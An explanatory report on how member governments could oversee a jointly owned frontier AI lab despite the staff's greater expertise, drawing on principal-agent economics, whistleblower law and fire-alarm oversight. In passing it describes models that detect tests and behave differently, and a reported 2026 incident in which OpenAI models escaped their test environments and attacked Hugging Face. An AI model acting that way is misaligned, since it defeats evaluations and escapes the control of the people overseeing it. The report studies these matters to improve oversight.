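# How governments can oversee a jointly owned AI lab whose technical staff know more than they do

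## What the governments must decide and what they cannot judge

A jointly governed AI lab is a research organisation that several governments own or direct together. It trains frontier models, the most capable AI models that anyone can build at the time. The governments' delegates vote in a council. The technical staff (the lab's researchers, engineers and technical managers) build and test the models and write the papers that delegates read before a vote. Under the founding rules, management decides most matters and the council decides the rest. These reserved decisions may include whether to start a large training run (the computation that produces or substantially improves a model) and whether to release the resulting model.

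In economics, a principal is a party that delegates a task and an agent is the party that carries it out. Here the governments are the principal and the lab is the agent. Agents commonly know more about the work than their principals do, which is often why the principals hired them. A frontier lab is a hard case because the science changes within months, while a delegate may be a diplomat or civil servant who also handles a dozen other issues. Expertise asymmetry is the lasting gap between the technical staff and the council in what they know or can judge. Where the gap is wide, the council may keep the formal right to decide while the people who frame the question and supply the evidence hold the real authority.

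### The European Future AI Initiative

The nearest thing to such a lab is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched a few days ago, on 2 December 2026, at a technology summit in Paris. According to the French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will be a non-profit lab for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities. The founders say it will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chip maker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million in seed funding over five years.

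The participating countries also plan to give the lab 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers for five years. (GPUs are the processors on which labs train AI models.) This is equivalent to roughly 11,400 GPUs running day and night.

EFAI's planned legal form is a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC). The OECD policy database entry *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)* (2025) describes an EDIC as a way for EU member states to set up multi-country digital projects faster and more simply. An EDIC has its own legal personality and governance structure, so states can build and operate something jointly through it. The European Commission has already established one for open digital infrastructure, and its *Commission to launch Digital Commons EDIC* (2025) explains that other member states can join later. The founding states sit in that consortium's general assembly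 and unanimously approved its director, according to NGI Commons' *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026). Member states in an EDIC can therefore have real power over appointments. Whether EFAI's members will also vote on technical matters is a separate question, and EFAI's consortium still awaits approval.

Little of EFAI's governance is public. Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, sits on the lab's advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Each state's exact commitment is not yet fixed, according to Paperjam's *IA*, a report from Luxembourg. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations.

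The initiative is an open-science lab, which makes one part of oversight easier because a ministry can ask its own universities to read any methods and results the researchers publish. *Frontier AI initiative*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), argues for a more closed institution. It comments on a plan by France, Germany and the Commission for a "European Frontier AI Initiative", which looks like EFAI's forerunner and was then due to start in the first quarter of 2026. CFG wanted the lab to do security-sensitive work with both civilian and military uses in-house, under careful institutional oversight. It also recommended a board that mixes technical and political members and can act without consensus. The timetable slipped, and on 6 February Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that the project's funding,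 location and leadership were still undecided.

### Proposals that reserve technical decisions to governments

Only proposals list in detail what governments might keep for themselves. The fullest is the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by Forethought in January 2026, which contains a plan and a plain-English draft treaty. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant human experts. He offers the plan as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

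MacAskill weighs a coalition of mostly democratic countries against three alternatives: a project run by the US government alone, private companies under regulation, and a global project led by the United Nations. He tentatively prefers the coalition, mainly because it would make it harder for any one country to end up controlling the technology. His model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that governments founded in 1964 and an American company initially managed. Nine countries would found the new body: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop the AI and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be.

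Most decisions in the Forethought plan need a simple majority of votes, and votes follow equity, of which the United States holds 52%. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine. Three of the major decisions are technical through and through:

- the alignment targets, meaning the fundamental rules for how the models should behave
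- the release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that let anyone who has them run it
- deployment, meaning that someone puts a model to use

The draft treaty in the appendix adds other decisions, such as which company gets the development contract and whether a country outside the project is in good standing. It also drops the condition about founding members and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Companies may buy up to 23% of the equity but get no vote for it. If they bought the full 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 remaining shares, or 67.5%, and could pass a major decision alone. MacAskill presumably does not intend this, since his summary gives the United States 52% of the votes. Still, only the requirement of six founders would reliably force the United States to persuade anyone else.

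Starting a training run is on neither list, so by default it would need only a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. The other members would have an indirect say, because a responsible scaling policy would need two-thirds of the votes. Such a policy is a set of commitments that tie further development to safety measures as models grow more capable. MacAskill is stricter about runs outside the project. A member country would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations, and would have to accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research.

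EFAI would fall below that threshold. A processor of the Nvidia H100 class performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 100 million hours yield about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Even if the lab used a whole year's public allowance to train one model, it would reach only about a seventh of MacAskill's threshold. Newer chips would narrow the gap, and he expects the threshold to change as training methods become more efficient.

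The Forethought plan covers how votes would be counted in much more detail than how the governments' representatives would reach a view on any of this. The draft treaty provides for an expert committee on one technical question, whether AGI has arrived. It also defines a safe model as one that has gone through extensive testing to minimise the risk of losing control of it. Somebody, most likely an employee of the contractor, would have to tell the governors whether the testing was extensive enough. MacAskill does list a related danger among the drawbacks of an international project, which is that bureaucracy could lead to incompetence and from there to disaster.

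### From training run to deployment

The order in which a lab works helps show what the governments would be voting on. Staff begin with small experiments, which they use to forecast how a larger model would perform. They then start the training run. The first and usually longest part is pre-training, in which a program feeds the model a huge amount of text and other data and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the data better. This can occupy thousands of processors for weeks or months. In post-training, the staff train the model further on examples, ratings and problems with checkable answers, until it follows instructions and behaves roughly as the alignment target specifies.

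Evaluation happens throughout this work and continues afterwards. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. Other evaluations test how the model behaves, for example whether it deceives its users. The scores depend heavily on method. A model that fails a task at the first attempt may succeed once staff give it better tools and a hundred attempts, so a low score can come from a weak model or a weak test.

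Next, the staff usually use the model inside the lab to write code and help run experiments. This internal deployment can precede any public release by weeks or months. In external deployment, outsiders use the model, normally over the internet, while the lab keeps the weights, can watch for misuse and can withdraw access. If the lab publishes the weights, however, anyone can copy and alter the model, and the lab cannot recall it.

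A council could in principle vote at any of these points:

- on the alignment target
- on starting a run, and on stopping or extending it midway
- on whether the evaluations suffice
- on internal deployment
- on external deployment
- on releasing the weights

The delegates' position differs from one decision to the next. Before a training run starts, the model does not exist, so they have only the staff's forecast to go on. By the time of external deployment there is plenty of evidence, but the lab has spent the money and its own people may already depend on the model for their daily work. MacAskill's list includes "when to deploy a model" without separating internal from external use. If that phrase is read to cover only external deployment, the contractor could use a new model for its own research for months without a vote.

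### An example lab

From here on, this report uses an invented lab as its example. Nine governments own the lab, and each has one vote. It has 1,500 staff and carries out four large training runs a year. The council has reserved the decisions to start a run and to deploy a model, including for use inside the lab, and management decides the rest. Each reserved decision needs a two-thirds vote, so six governments must agree and any four can block.

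If every run produces one model, and every model is deployed internally and then externally, the council's nine delegates face twelve votes a year, or one a month. The 1,500 people opposite them work on this full time.

### Three gaps between council and staff

The gap in expertise between the governments and the lab's staff involves several problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Suppose the example lab has finished a training run and the staff ask the council to approve external deployment.

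The council may lack facts that the staff know. For example, an early version of the model might have given useful advice on growing a dangerous pathogen before a later round of training suppressed those answers, while the paper for the council contains only the final score. The delegates would understand what happened if someone told them. This gap closes when the staff disclose what they know, and it is smaller from the start at an open-science lab.

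Suppose the paper includes everything, and the delegates read that the model correctly answered 30% of a set of questions about laboratory procedures. Whether 30% is reassuring depends on how hard the questions were, how well human specialists do on them, and how much effort the staff put into drawing out the model's best performance. Only the staff can tell what the result means, even though the delegates have read the same paper. Disclosing more will not solve this problem and can make it worse, because a longer paper is harder to read. The council needs someone who has the skill to interpret the paper and whose judgement it has reason to trust.

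The question gap is harder for the delegates themselves to notice. A model may behave better in a test because it has picked up signs that it is being tested. Delegates who have never heard of this possibility will not ask about it, and staff who answer every question fully and honestly may never bring it up. Neither an adviser who only answers the delegates' questions nor a duty to hand over documents on request closes this gap, because both depend on the delegates knowing what to ask for.

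Disclosure duties are probably the easiest remedy to write into a treaty, but they address only the fact gap. A government that relies on them alone may believe it has addressed all three gaps.

Governments often decide on things they do not understand. Ministers license medicines and nuclear plants without being pharmacologists or engineers. Delegates can do the same to some extent, because part of every reserved decision is not technical. The staff are better placed to estimate how likely the model is to help someone build a weapon, but the delegates have the mandate and the competence to decide how much of that risk nine countries should accept in return for the model's benefits. When staff end a paper with "we recommend deployment", they have already made that political choice along with the estimate. Ministers who license medicines can also rely on agencies with their own scientists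 and decades of settled method, which a new council would lack at first.

The staff may not fully understand the research either, if they leave parts of it to AI systems. The project in the Forethought plan aims to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks, including AI research. Well before AI reaches that point, a delegate who asks why the staff chose a certain test may learn that a model designed it and an engineer looked over the result. The engineer is then in a position a little like the delegate's, and even a council that knew everything the staff know would not understand what the staff had failed to grasp.

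## Finding where the staff hold the real decision

Early in the twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber wrote in *Bureaucracy* that political masters are always amateurs compared with their trained officials, whether the master is a monarch, a parliament or a whole electorate. Frederick the Great's decrees to abolish serfdom in Prussia failed because his officials ignored them as the ideas of an amateur. Weber also observed that officials increase their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret, and that they prefer a poorly informed parliament.

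Still, he denied that being indispensable makes a group powerful. Slave economies could not function without slaves, yet the slaves had no power. The council therefore has to find out, probably decision by decision, how much the lab's technical staff really decide. Economists have worked out fairly precisely what it should look for.

### When a council can only approve

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal (here the council) who keeps the right to decide and an agent (here the staff) who makes proposals. They can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first all the projects look alike, and for each side at least one would be very bad. Both sides then try to learn what the projects are worth. The council succeeds with probability E and the staff with probability e.

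If the council finds out, it picks its own favourite, whatever the staff propose. If only the staff find out, they propose their favourite and the council approves it, because a project chosen blindly could be much worse and the staff's choice is on average better than doing nothing. If neither side finds out, no project goes ahead. The staff therefore hold the real decision in (1 − E)e of all cases, although the council has the right to overrule them every time.

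| E | e | Council decides | Staff decide | Nobody knows enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 40% | 54% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% | 36% | 24% |

The last row shows the drawback of closer oversight. In the model, staff who expect the council to overrule them put less work into finding a good project. Here their success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.6, in proportion to the chance that the council leaves the choice to them, and the share of cases in which nobody knows enough rises to 24%.

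Whether the extra oversight is worthwhile depends on what Aghion and Tirole call congruence, the share of its best possible result that the council can expect when the staff get their way. If congruence is 90%, moving from the first row to the last lowers the council's average result from 83% of the best possible to 72%. If it is 50%, the same move raises the average from just over 50% to 58%. In this example, the move helps the council only if congruence is below two-thirds, before counting the cost of the oversight itself.

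Some kinds of checking do not reduce initiative. Aghion and Tirole distinguish their model from situations in which both sides know in advance that an action, such as embezzlement, is wrong. In those situations, closer checking makes the agent behave better. A lab has both kinds of work. Checking whether the staff ran a required safety test should reduce their initiative only a little, while second-guessing their choice of research direction may reduce it a lot.

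Several ordinary conditions keep E low. The delegates in the example lab face twelve votes a year on top of their other duties. Urgency lowers E further, because in the model a principal investigates less when the decision will soon lose its value. With nine governments, a delegate who studies a paper properly does all the work while their own government gets perhaps a ninth of the benefit, so each delegate may leave the reading to the other eight. Governments that want different things have more reason to read for themselves, but the staff may then be able to play them off against one another.

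Reserving a decision can also make the staff less forthcoming. When they help the council understand a question, they make it more likely to choose for itself. In the model, they gain from helping only if the council's favourite option is worth more to them than a fraction e of the value of their own favourite. At e = 0.9, that means more than 90%. Very well-informed staff who disagree with the council even mildly therefore have a reason to keep quiet.

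### What biased staff can credibly say

A delegate might suggest simply asking the staff. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) modelled how much a decision-maker can learn from an expert who is free to say anything and whose claims the decision-maker cannot check.

Suppose the council must decide how widely to deploy a model, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (publish the weights). The staff know which value is best for the council, while the council knows only that every value is equally likely to be best. The staff prefer a value that is higher than the council's best by b, their bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the decision and the value that side prefers.

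With b = 0.1, exact reports cannot work. If the council believed every number, staff who knew that the right answer was 0.5 would report 0.6. The council would expect this and subtract 0.1, the staff would then report 0.7, and so on until the reports carried no information. The staff can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The council responds with the midpoint of the range, 0.15 for the first message and 0.65 for the second. Staff who know that the right answer is 0.3 want 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so they have no preference between the messages. They prefer the low message if the right answer is below 0.3 and the high one if it is above.

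More precise messages require more ranges, and each range must be 4b longer than the one before it so that staff at the boundary have no reason to misreport. N ranges therefore fit between 0 and 1 only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. If the bias b is 0.01, the staff can send at most seven different messages, and if it is 0.05, at most three. If b is 0.25 or more, they can't convey anything, even if they want to.

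At b = 0.1, "below 0.3" narrows the answer down much more than "above 0.3", so the council learns more from a warning by staff who are eager to deploy than from their reassurance. If the staff are too cautious by the same amount, the dividing line moves to 0.7 and the council learns more from their reassurance. Delegates need to know the direction of the bias as well as its size, and the model assumes they know both.

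It is not obvious whether researchers in an AI lab will favour releasing a model or holding it back. They may want to see a model they have spent a year on in use, or fear that a rival will release one first. They may also fear the technology itself. Their career interests can favour either choice, since a famous release helps a researcher find the next job and a public accident makes that harder.

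*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) collects statements from September 2026 that show how mixed motives are inside AI labs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the industry must slow down, but also that democracies feel they have to keep a lead over China. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the testing of Anthropic's alignment methods, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% but stayed at the company. Staff at a jointly owned lab might feel less commercial pressure than these three did at a private company, but they would come from the same profession.

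The same person may be eager to start a training run and wary of publishing the weights. A council that discounts everything the staff say by the same amount will often correct in the wrong direction. Staff also differ from one another, which is one reason to hear two or more experts.

### Why better experts may tell less

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert can lie freely. Much of what a lab reports is harder to fake, because other people can check the logs and test results. The economist Paul Milgrom showed that experts may disclose all evidence of this kind if the listener treats silence as the worst possible news, since anyone with better news then has a reason to share it. *Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa, 2024) describes a situation in which this fails.

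In this model, the adviser wants policy to stay closer to the status quo than the leader does. The adviser has a piece of evidence, which they can show or hide but not alter, and gets a fixed reward for showing it. The leader changes policy more when the evidence comes from a competent adviser. A competent adviser who dislikes change therefore has more to lose by showing it than a less competent one does.

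In one case, the adviser wants no change at all and the reward is 1 in the model's units. If the adviser's evidence is as precise as what the leader already knows, the adviser shows it about 84% of the time. If it is four times as precise, the adviser shows it about 74% of the time. The adviser hides the results furthest from what the leader expected, which are the ones that would have changed policy most. When the adviser stays silent, the leader can infer that the result was extreme but not in which direction, and so leaves policy where it is.

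A duty to disclose helps if the results already exist, but Denisenko and colleagues find that it can backfire when advisers can choose whether to run the test, because the most competent ones may prefer not to find out. In one of their motivating cases, the US Department of Defense commissioned a study of possible savings, and officials restricted its circulation after it found far more waste than they had expected. Under a strict disclosure rule, they might never have commissioned it. A council that demands all test results should therefore also decide which tests the staff have to run.

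The result depends on a bias towards the status quo, so it is not a general reason to hire worse researchers. If the adviser wants to push policy in one direction by a constant amount, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, more competent advisers reveal more. Both biases seem possible in a lab. Staff may want to deploy a little more than the council does, and they may want to protect a research plan for which they have already booked computing time and hired a team.

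### When international organisations depart from their mandates

*Delegation under anarchy*, by the political scientists Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, examines what happens when governments delegate work to a joint body. It calls independent action by the body that the governments do not want "agency slack". This includes shirking, where the body makes too little effort, and slippage, where it moves policy towards its own preferences. The paper concludes that an international body is not inherently harder to control than a domestic one.

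Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, compared sixteen United Nations institutions to see which of them slacked. They inferred slack from how member states reacted, for example by hiring an outside evaluator, setting up a monitoring committee, or cutting the budget or the staff. They counted one institution twice, before and after a reorganisation, and found slack in eleven of the seventeen cases. Nine of the eleven had at least one of two combinations of features:

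- staffing rules that favour the organisation, together with wide access for outside parties such as companies and charities
- staffing rules that favour the organisation, together with a vague mandate and a lot of delegation inside the organisation

Staffing rules appear in both, and a joint lab could hardly avoid them. Heldt and colleagues count competitive recruitment as a rule that favours the organisation, and it is common. According to *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations*, the EU, the International Monetary Fund, the World Health Organization and UNESCO have recruited staff without members' explicit approval since their creation. If a lab needed nine governments to approve every engineer, it would lose most of the good ones to companies.

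Two UN bodies are exceptions. At the Food and Agriculture Organization, management controlled hiring but there was little sign of slack, which Heldt and colleagues attribute to short contracts and a narrow mandate. At the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, member states controlled much of the staffing through earmarked funding, and slack occurred anyway. For a lab, a precise mandate looks less damaging than short contracts, because staff who leave take with them the knowledge that the council lacks.

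Heldt and colleagues acknowledge that governments cut budgets for other reasons too, and that some slack may go unpunished. The second limitation matters here because members who cannot judge a frontier lab's work may never notice the slack, and so never react to it. The lab could then look well behaved on this measure for years.

### A register of decisions

A council can look for the same problem in its own lab by keeping a register of decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs record who supplied the evidence for each consequential decision, who challenged it beforehand, who decided, whether anyone could still stop it, and what followed. They want the record to include the choices that lead up to a release, since there may be hundreds of them. The council's first version needs to list only who proposes each choice, who can refuse it, and who could notice an error.

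The easiest way to start is to take one recent vote and work backwards. Suppose the council of the example lab approved external deployment after reading about the 30% score on laboratory procedures. The register might look like this:

| Choice behind the vote | Who proposes | Who can refuse | Who could notice an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data to leave out of training | Data team | Head of training | Data team |
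| Which dangerous abilities to test | Evaluation team | Head of evaluation | Evaluation team |
| How many attempts and which tools the model gets in the test | One engineer | Nobody | The same engineer |
| Which incidents count as minor | Engineer on duty | Security manager | Security team, if it reads the logs |
| What the council's paper contains | Director's office | Director | Anyone who ran the tests |
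| Whether to deploy | Director | Any four governments | Delegates, from the paper alone |

The third line is the most worrying. If the model would have scored 60% with better tools and more attempts, the engineer who chose the test conditions had more influence on the vote than any delegate. The engineer may have acted in good faith, and may not even have thought of the choice as a decision. In the last line, the governments can refuse only what they can see after everyone listed above them has chosen.

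Whoever compiles the register should ask for people's names rather than an entry like "the safety team", so that a particular person can explain each choice afterwards. The last column needs particular care, because noticing an error takes both access and understanding. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers, who on paper could have noticed the problem in May 2026, saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents that month but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

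The council should then check the entries against how decisions are made in practice. Aghion and Tirole suggest using questionnaires, reviewing whom past decisions favoured, and counting how often superiors overruled the staff. They warn that the count can mislead, because staff do not propose what they expect to be rejected. If the example council approves all 36 proposals over three years, it may be approving whatever the staff propose, or the staff may have learned to propose only what it will accept. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, which would help the council tell which is happening.

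Once the register is filled in, the council can reassign some decisions. Aghion and Tirole's analysis suggests keeping those where the council has a lot at stake and the staff's preferred choice is likely to be bad for it, and formally handing the staff those that matter mainly to them. Giving up minor votes leaves the delegates more time for the remaining decisions, which raises E for those decisions. For the engineer's choice of test conditions, the council could approve a testing protocol before the run starts, or give someone outside the engineer's team the power to reject the choice. The register should also record who decides which options reach the council, since that person controls the agenda.

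A register can easily become a formality. Staff may record a challenge after the decision, when it can no longer change anything. Junior staff may avoid objecting if their names will circulate, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep challengers' names out of the published summary. Their proposal dates from October 2026, so it has no track record in AI labs yet. It would also take staff time, which is a reason to begin with one or two votes a year.

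### Authority over a far more capable party

A sceptic could say that none of this gives the council real authority, because if the staff understand the work and the council does not, the staff can satisfy any procedure the council designs.

The most developed version of this argument concerns AI systems. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that oversight works as long as the gap in ability is limited. Legislators know less than central bankers, but with the help of staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. These checks are fairly independent, so one can be weak while the others hold. If those being overseen are radically more capable than their overseers, the checks fail together, because they all rely on the overseers' ability to judge performance.

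The advantage that a lab's human staff have over a government is limited, because they have no abilities that other people lack and the government can hire someone with the same training. But a lab is harder to oversee than a central bank in one respect. Inflation figures are published every month, while a lab that takes too much risk with a dangerous model may produce only good results until an accident happens.

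The council can also refuse projects without understanding the work. Aghion and Tirole note that their rubber-stamping result holds only if the principal prefers any project the staff might propose to no project at all. If one possible project would do real harm and the evidence is checkable, an uninformed principal can refuse everything until the staff show evidence that rules the harmful one out. Four governments in the example lab could do this together. Refusal works less well when delay would be damaging, for instance because a rival lab is a few months behind. Publicity can also help the council. Weber thought a constitutional king could control experts better than an absolute monarch could, because the king heard public criticism of them while the monarch had only the officials to rely on. The council of an open-science lab has some of the same advantage.

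Both remedies weaken as AI systems do more of the work. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Rost compares six ways of governing AI and finds that disclosure helps most where a company is merely keeping a method secret. It helps less with frontier models that can recognise a test and change their behaviour, because even someone with full access to the weights and training logs cannot be sure what such a model will do. Rost was the only rater and offers the pattern as a hypothesis, since the most capable systems in the sample also had the weakest institutions around them.

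A council could use its register to watch for this shift. If a model proposes the test conditions and only another model could notice an error in them, the council can still refuse approval. But refusing is no longer useful, because the staff can't supply the evidence the council would need to know when to approve.

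## Choosing between routine inspection and waiting for alarms

Once a council has filled in its register of decisions, it knows who could notice each kind of error. It can wait for complaints about errors that users or outside testers could notice, but it needs routine inspections to find those that only the engineer who made the choice could notice.

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) named these two approaches police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight, terms political scientists still use. In police-patrol oversight, a legislature examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets rules that let citizens and interest groups complain, and it steps in when they do.

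McCubbins and Schwartz disputed other scholars' claim that the US Congress neglected oversight. They argued that legislators had sensibly chosen to rely on alarms, meaning complaints from outsiders, instead of routine inspection. Routine inspection takes up time on decisions that harmed nobody, and a small sample can miss the few harmful ones. With alarms, outsiders do most of the work of finding violations. Their complaints also make violations easier to recognise, because a law's goals may be so vague that an inspector cannot tell whether an agency has broken it until somebody describes a specific injury. Officials who expect complaints may also behave better.

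Congress nevertheless seems to patrol more than this theory predicts. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) found that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) also describe committees that put considerable resources into monitoring, although some of that work is a response to alarms. Alarms need legislators' attention too. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that individual legislators occasionally have to intervene before the formal procedures have any effect. But the number of oversight activities does not show how many violations they uncover, so the case for patrols at a lab depends mostly on what alarms would miss there.

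### When an alarm is informative

*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) works out when legislators can learn enough to cope with officials' expertise, whereas some scholars assume that experts will always mislead the politicians above them, and others that oversight will always stop them. When legislators cannot learn enough, delegating a decision may amount to giving it up. The council can learn from an alarm only if the person who raises it can observe the problem, has a reason to speak, and is believable.

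Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, call people who raise alarms sentinels and review what happens when sentinels have their own interests. Students complain when their grades are too low but not when they are too high, and people who deal with a public agency behave in much the same way, as would a lab's users. Someone whose harmless chemistry question the model refused may well complain, while someone who got useful advice on making a weapon will not. A council that listened only to users would push the lab towards a model that refuses too little.

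Sentinels can also raise the alarm too often. On a three-judge American appeals panel, one judge's dissent can alert the Supreme Court that the other two have departed from its doctrine. But a judge with extreme views may dissent so often that the Supreme Court stops paying attention. At a lab, a researcher who believes that all frontier training is too dangerous would object to every run, so the delegates would learn little from any one objection. They would learn more from the objection of a colleague who had supported the last ten runs.

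Cameron and Gordon's model is about elections. A challenger has a strong incentive to search for an incumbent's failures, so challengers can be very informative, but only if voters can check their accusations with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss them as fake. The same condition applies to accusations against a lab. Those that Jacob Coxon made on leaving Anthropic gave outsiders little they could check quickly. If an employee reports that nobody monitored a particular test on a particular night, an inspector with access to the logs may be able to confirm or refute the report in an afternoon.

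### Who could raise the alarm

| Who | What they can notice | Why they may stay silent or mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Potentially any step, including internal deployment | Fear of dismissal, loyalty to colleagues |
| Outside testers | How the version they receive behaves | They need the lab's permission to test the next model |
| Users | Faults in a released model | They don't report dangerous help that they wanted |
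| Other labs | Intrusions into their own systems, errors in published work | They may want to slow down a rival |

Outsiders cannot see a test that staff made too easy, a worrying result that somebody left out of the council's paper, or a model that researchers use inside the lab before the council has approved it, so they find out about these problems only if the consequences reach them.

In 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story in Business Standard, reports that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn that nobody was properly monitoring tests of the newest models. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.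 The employees say the company added no security measures.

These employees could observe the problem, were willing to speak, and made a claim that the company could have checked. Their alarm failed because it went to people who wanted to keep to a schedule. A joint lab therefore needs a way for staff to report to the council without going through management.

Staff also need to believe that they can raise an alarm safely. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside investigators from Redwood Research and from METR, a non-profit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave communication with METR as the reason and put nothing in writing. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to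 safety* (2026), the company replies that all three had repeatedly broken its rules on sensitive information, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Most colleagues probably can't either, and that doubt may be enough to keep some of them from raising concerns.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

California has the most specific law in force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (METR, 2026). LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a violation of the law, such as the company making a false statement about its safety measures or failing to report a serious incident.

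The rules are narrower for a danger that breaks no law. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents may report one, and only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who sees a colleague skip a test can hardly work out whether 40 people are at risk or 60. New York's general whistleblower law covers dangers to public health and safety without any such threshold, and AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends it as the model for AI.

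SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors or outside evaluators, although a panel convened by California's governor had recommended covering contractors and third parties. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* traces the narrower wording to bargaining with industry shortly before the law passed. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is trivial for a large developer, though the employee can also sue.

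The most useful part of SB 53 for a joint lab is its internal reporting channel. Large developers must let the relevant employees report anonymously, update them every month on what the company has done in response, and inform the board every quarter. The founding governments could copy this, with the council in the board's place. They would still need someone who can understand the reports. LawAI says California's agencies will likewise need specialist expertise to evaluate what they receive.

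The EU code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and other developers have signed includes whistleblower protection. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the European Commission. The AI Act also extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects whistleblowers' relatives too, which matters because both partners in a couple may work for the same lab. But the directive may not cover reports of a danger that no rule forbids.

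The main US federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths, and would cover contractors and former employees. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but object to a phrase that would also require the whistleblower to show that the company failed to respond appropriately, because a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. They also note that researchers at an independent testing organisation may be unprotected, because they work for neither the lab nor one of its paid contractors.

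The definition of who is protected can decide most whistleblower cases. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected employees who reported fraud at listed companies. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the person worked for a subsidiary. In the Forethought plan, the researchers would work for a contractor, not the international project itself, so the founding rules would have to mention them explicitly.

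*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reviewed the federal proposals in August, when none had become law. By then, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also put nearly identical protections into an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the protections their best chance of a vote. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Democrats won both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the shape of any AI legislation as still unclear. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse.

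There seems to be no public case yet of an AI researcher relying on SB 53, and NPR's account of the October dismissals includes none, so it is hard to say how well such laws work. They also may not apply to a joint lab. Treaty organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so if the governments choose that legal form, they will have to write whistleblower protection and an independent route of appeal into the lab's own rules.

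### Why nine governments may inspect too little

Each government in the example lab has a reason to leave inspections to the others, just as each delegate has a reason to leave the reading of papers to the other eight. Suppose an inspection costs €300,000 and is worth €100,000 to each government. It would be worth €900,000 to the nine together, but no government would pay for it alone.

Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, modelled this problem with two legislative committees that oversee one agency. Whatever one committee learns, the other learns too, so they may do too little oversight even if they want exactly the same thing from the agency. This applies to alarms as well as patrols if following up a complaint takes time.

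Better inspection methods can make things worse. Suppose two governments would each gain €1 million from learning the truth about a decision. An inspection costs €245,000 and succeeds half the time. If one government inspects, a second inspection raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 50% to 75%. The increase is worth €250,000 to the second government, so it inspects too.

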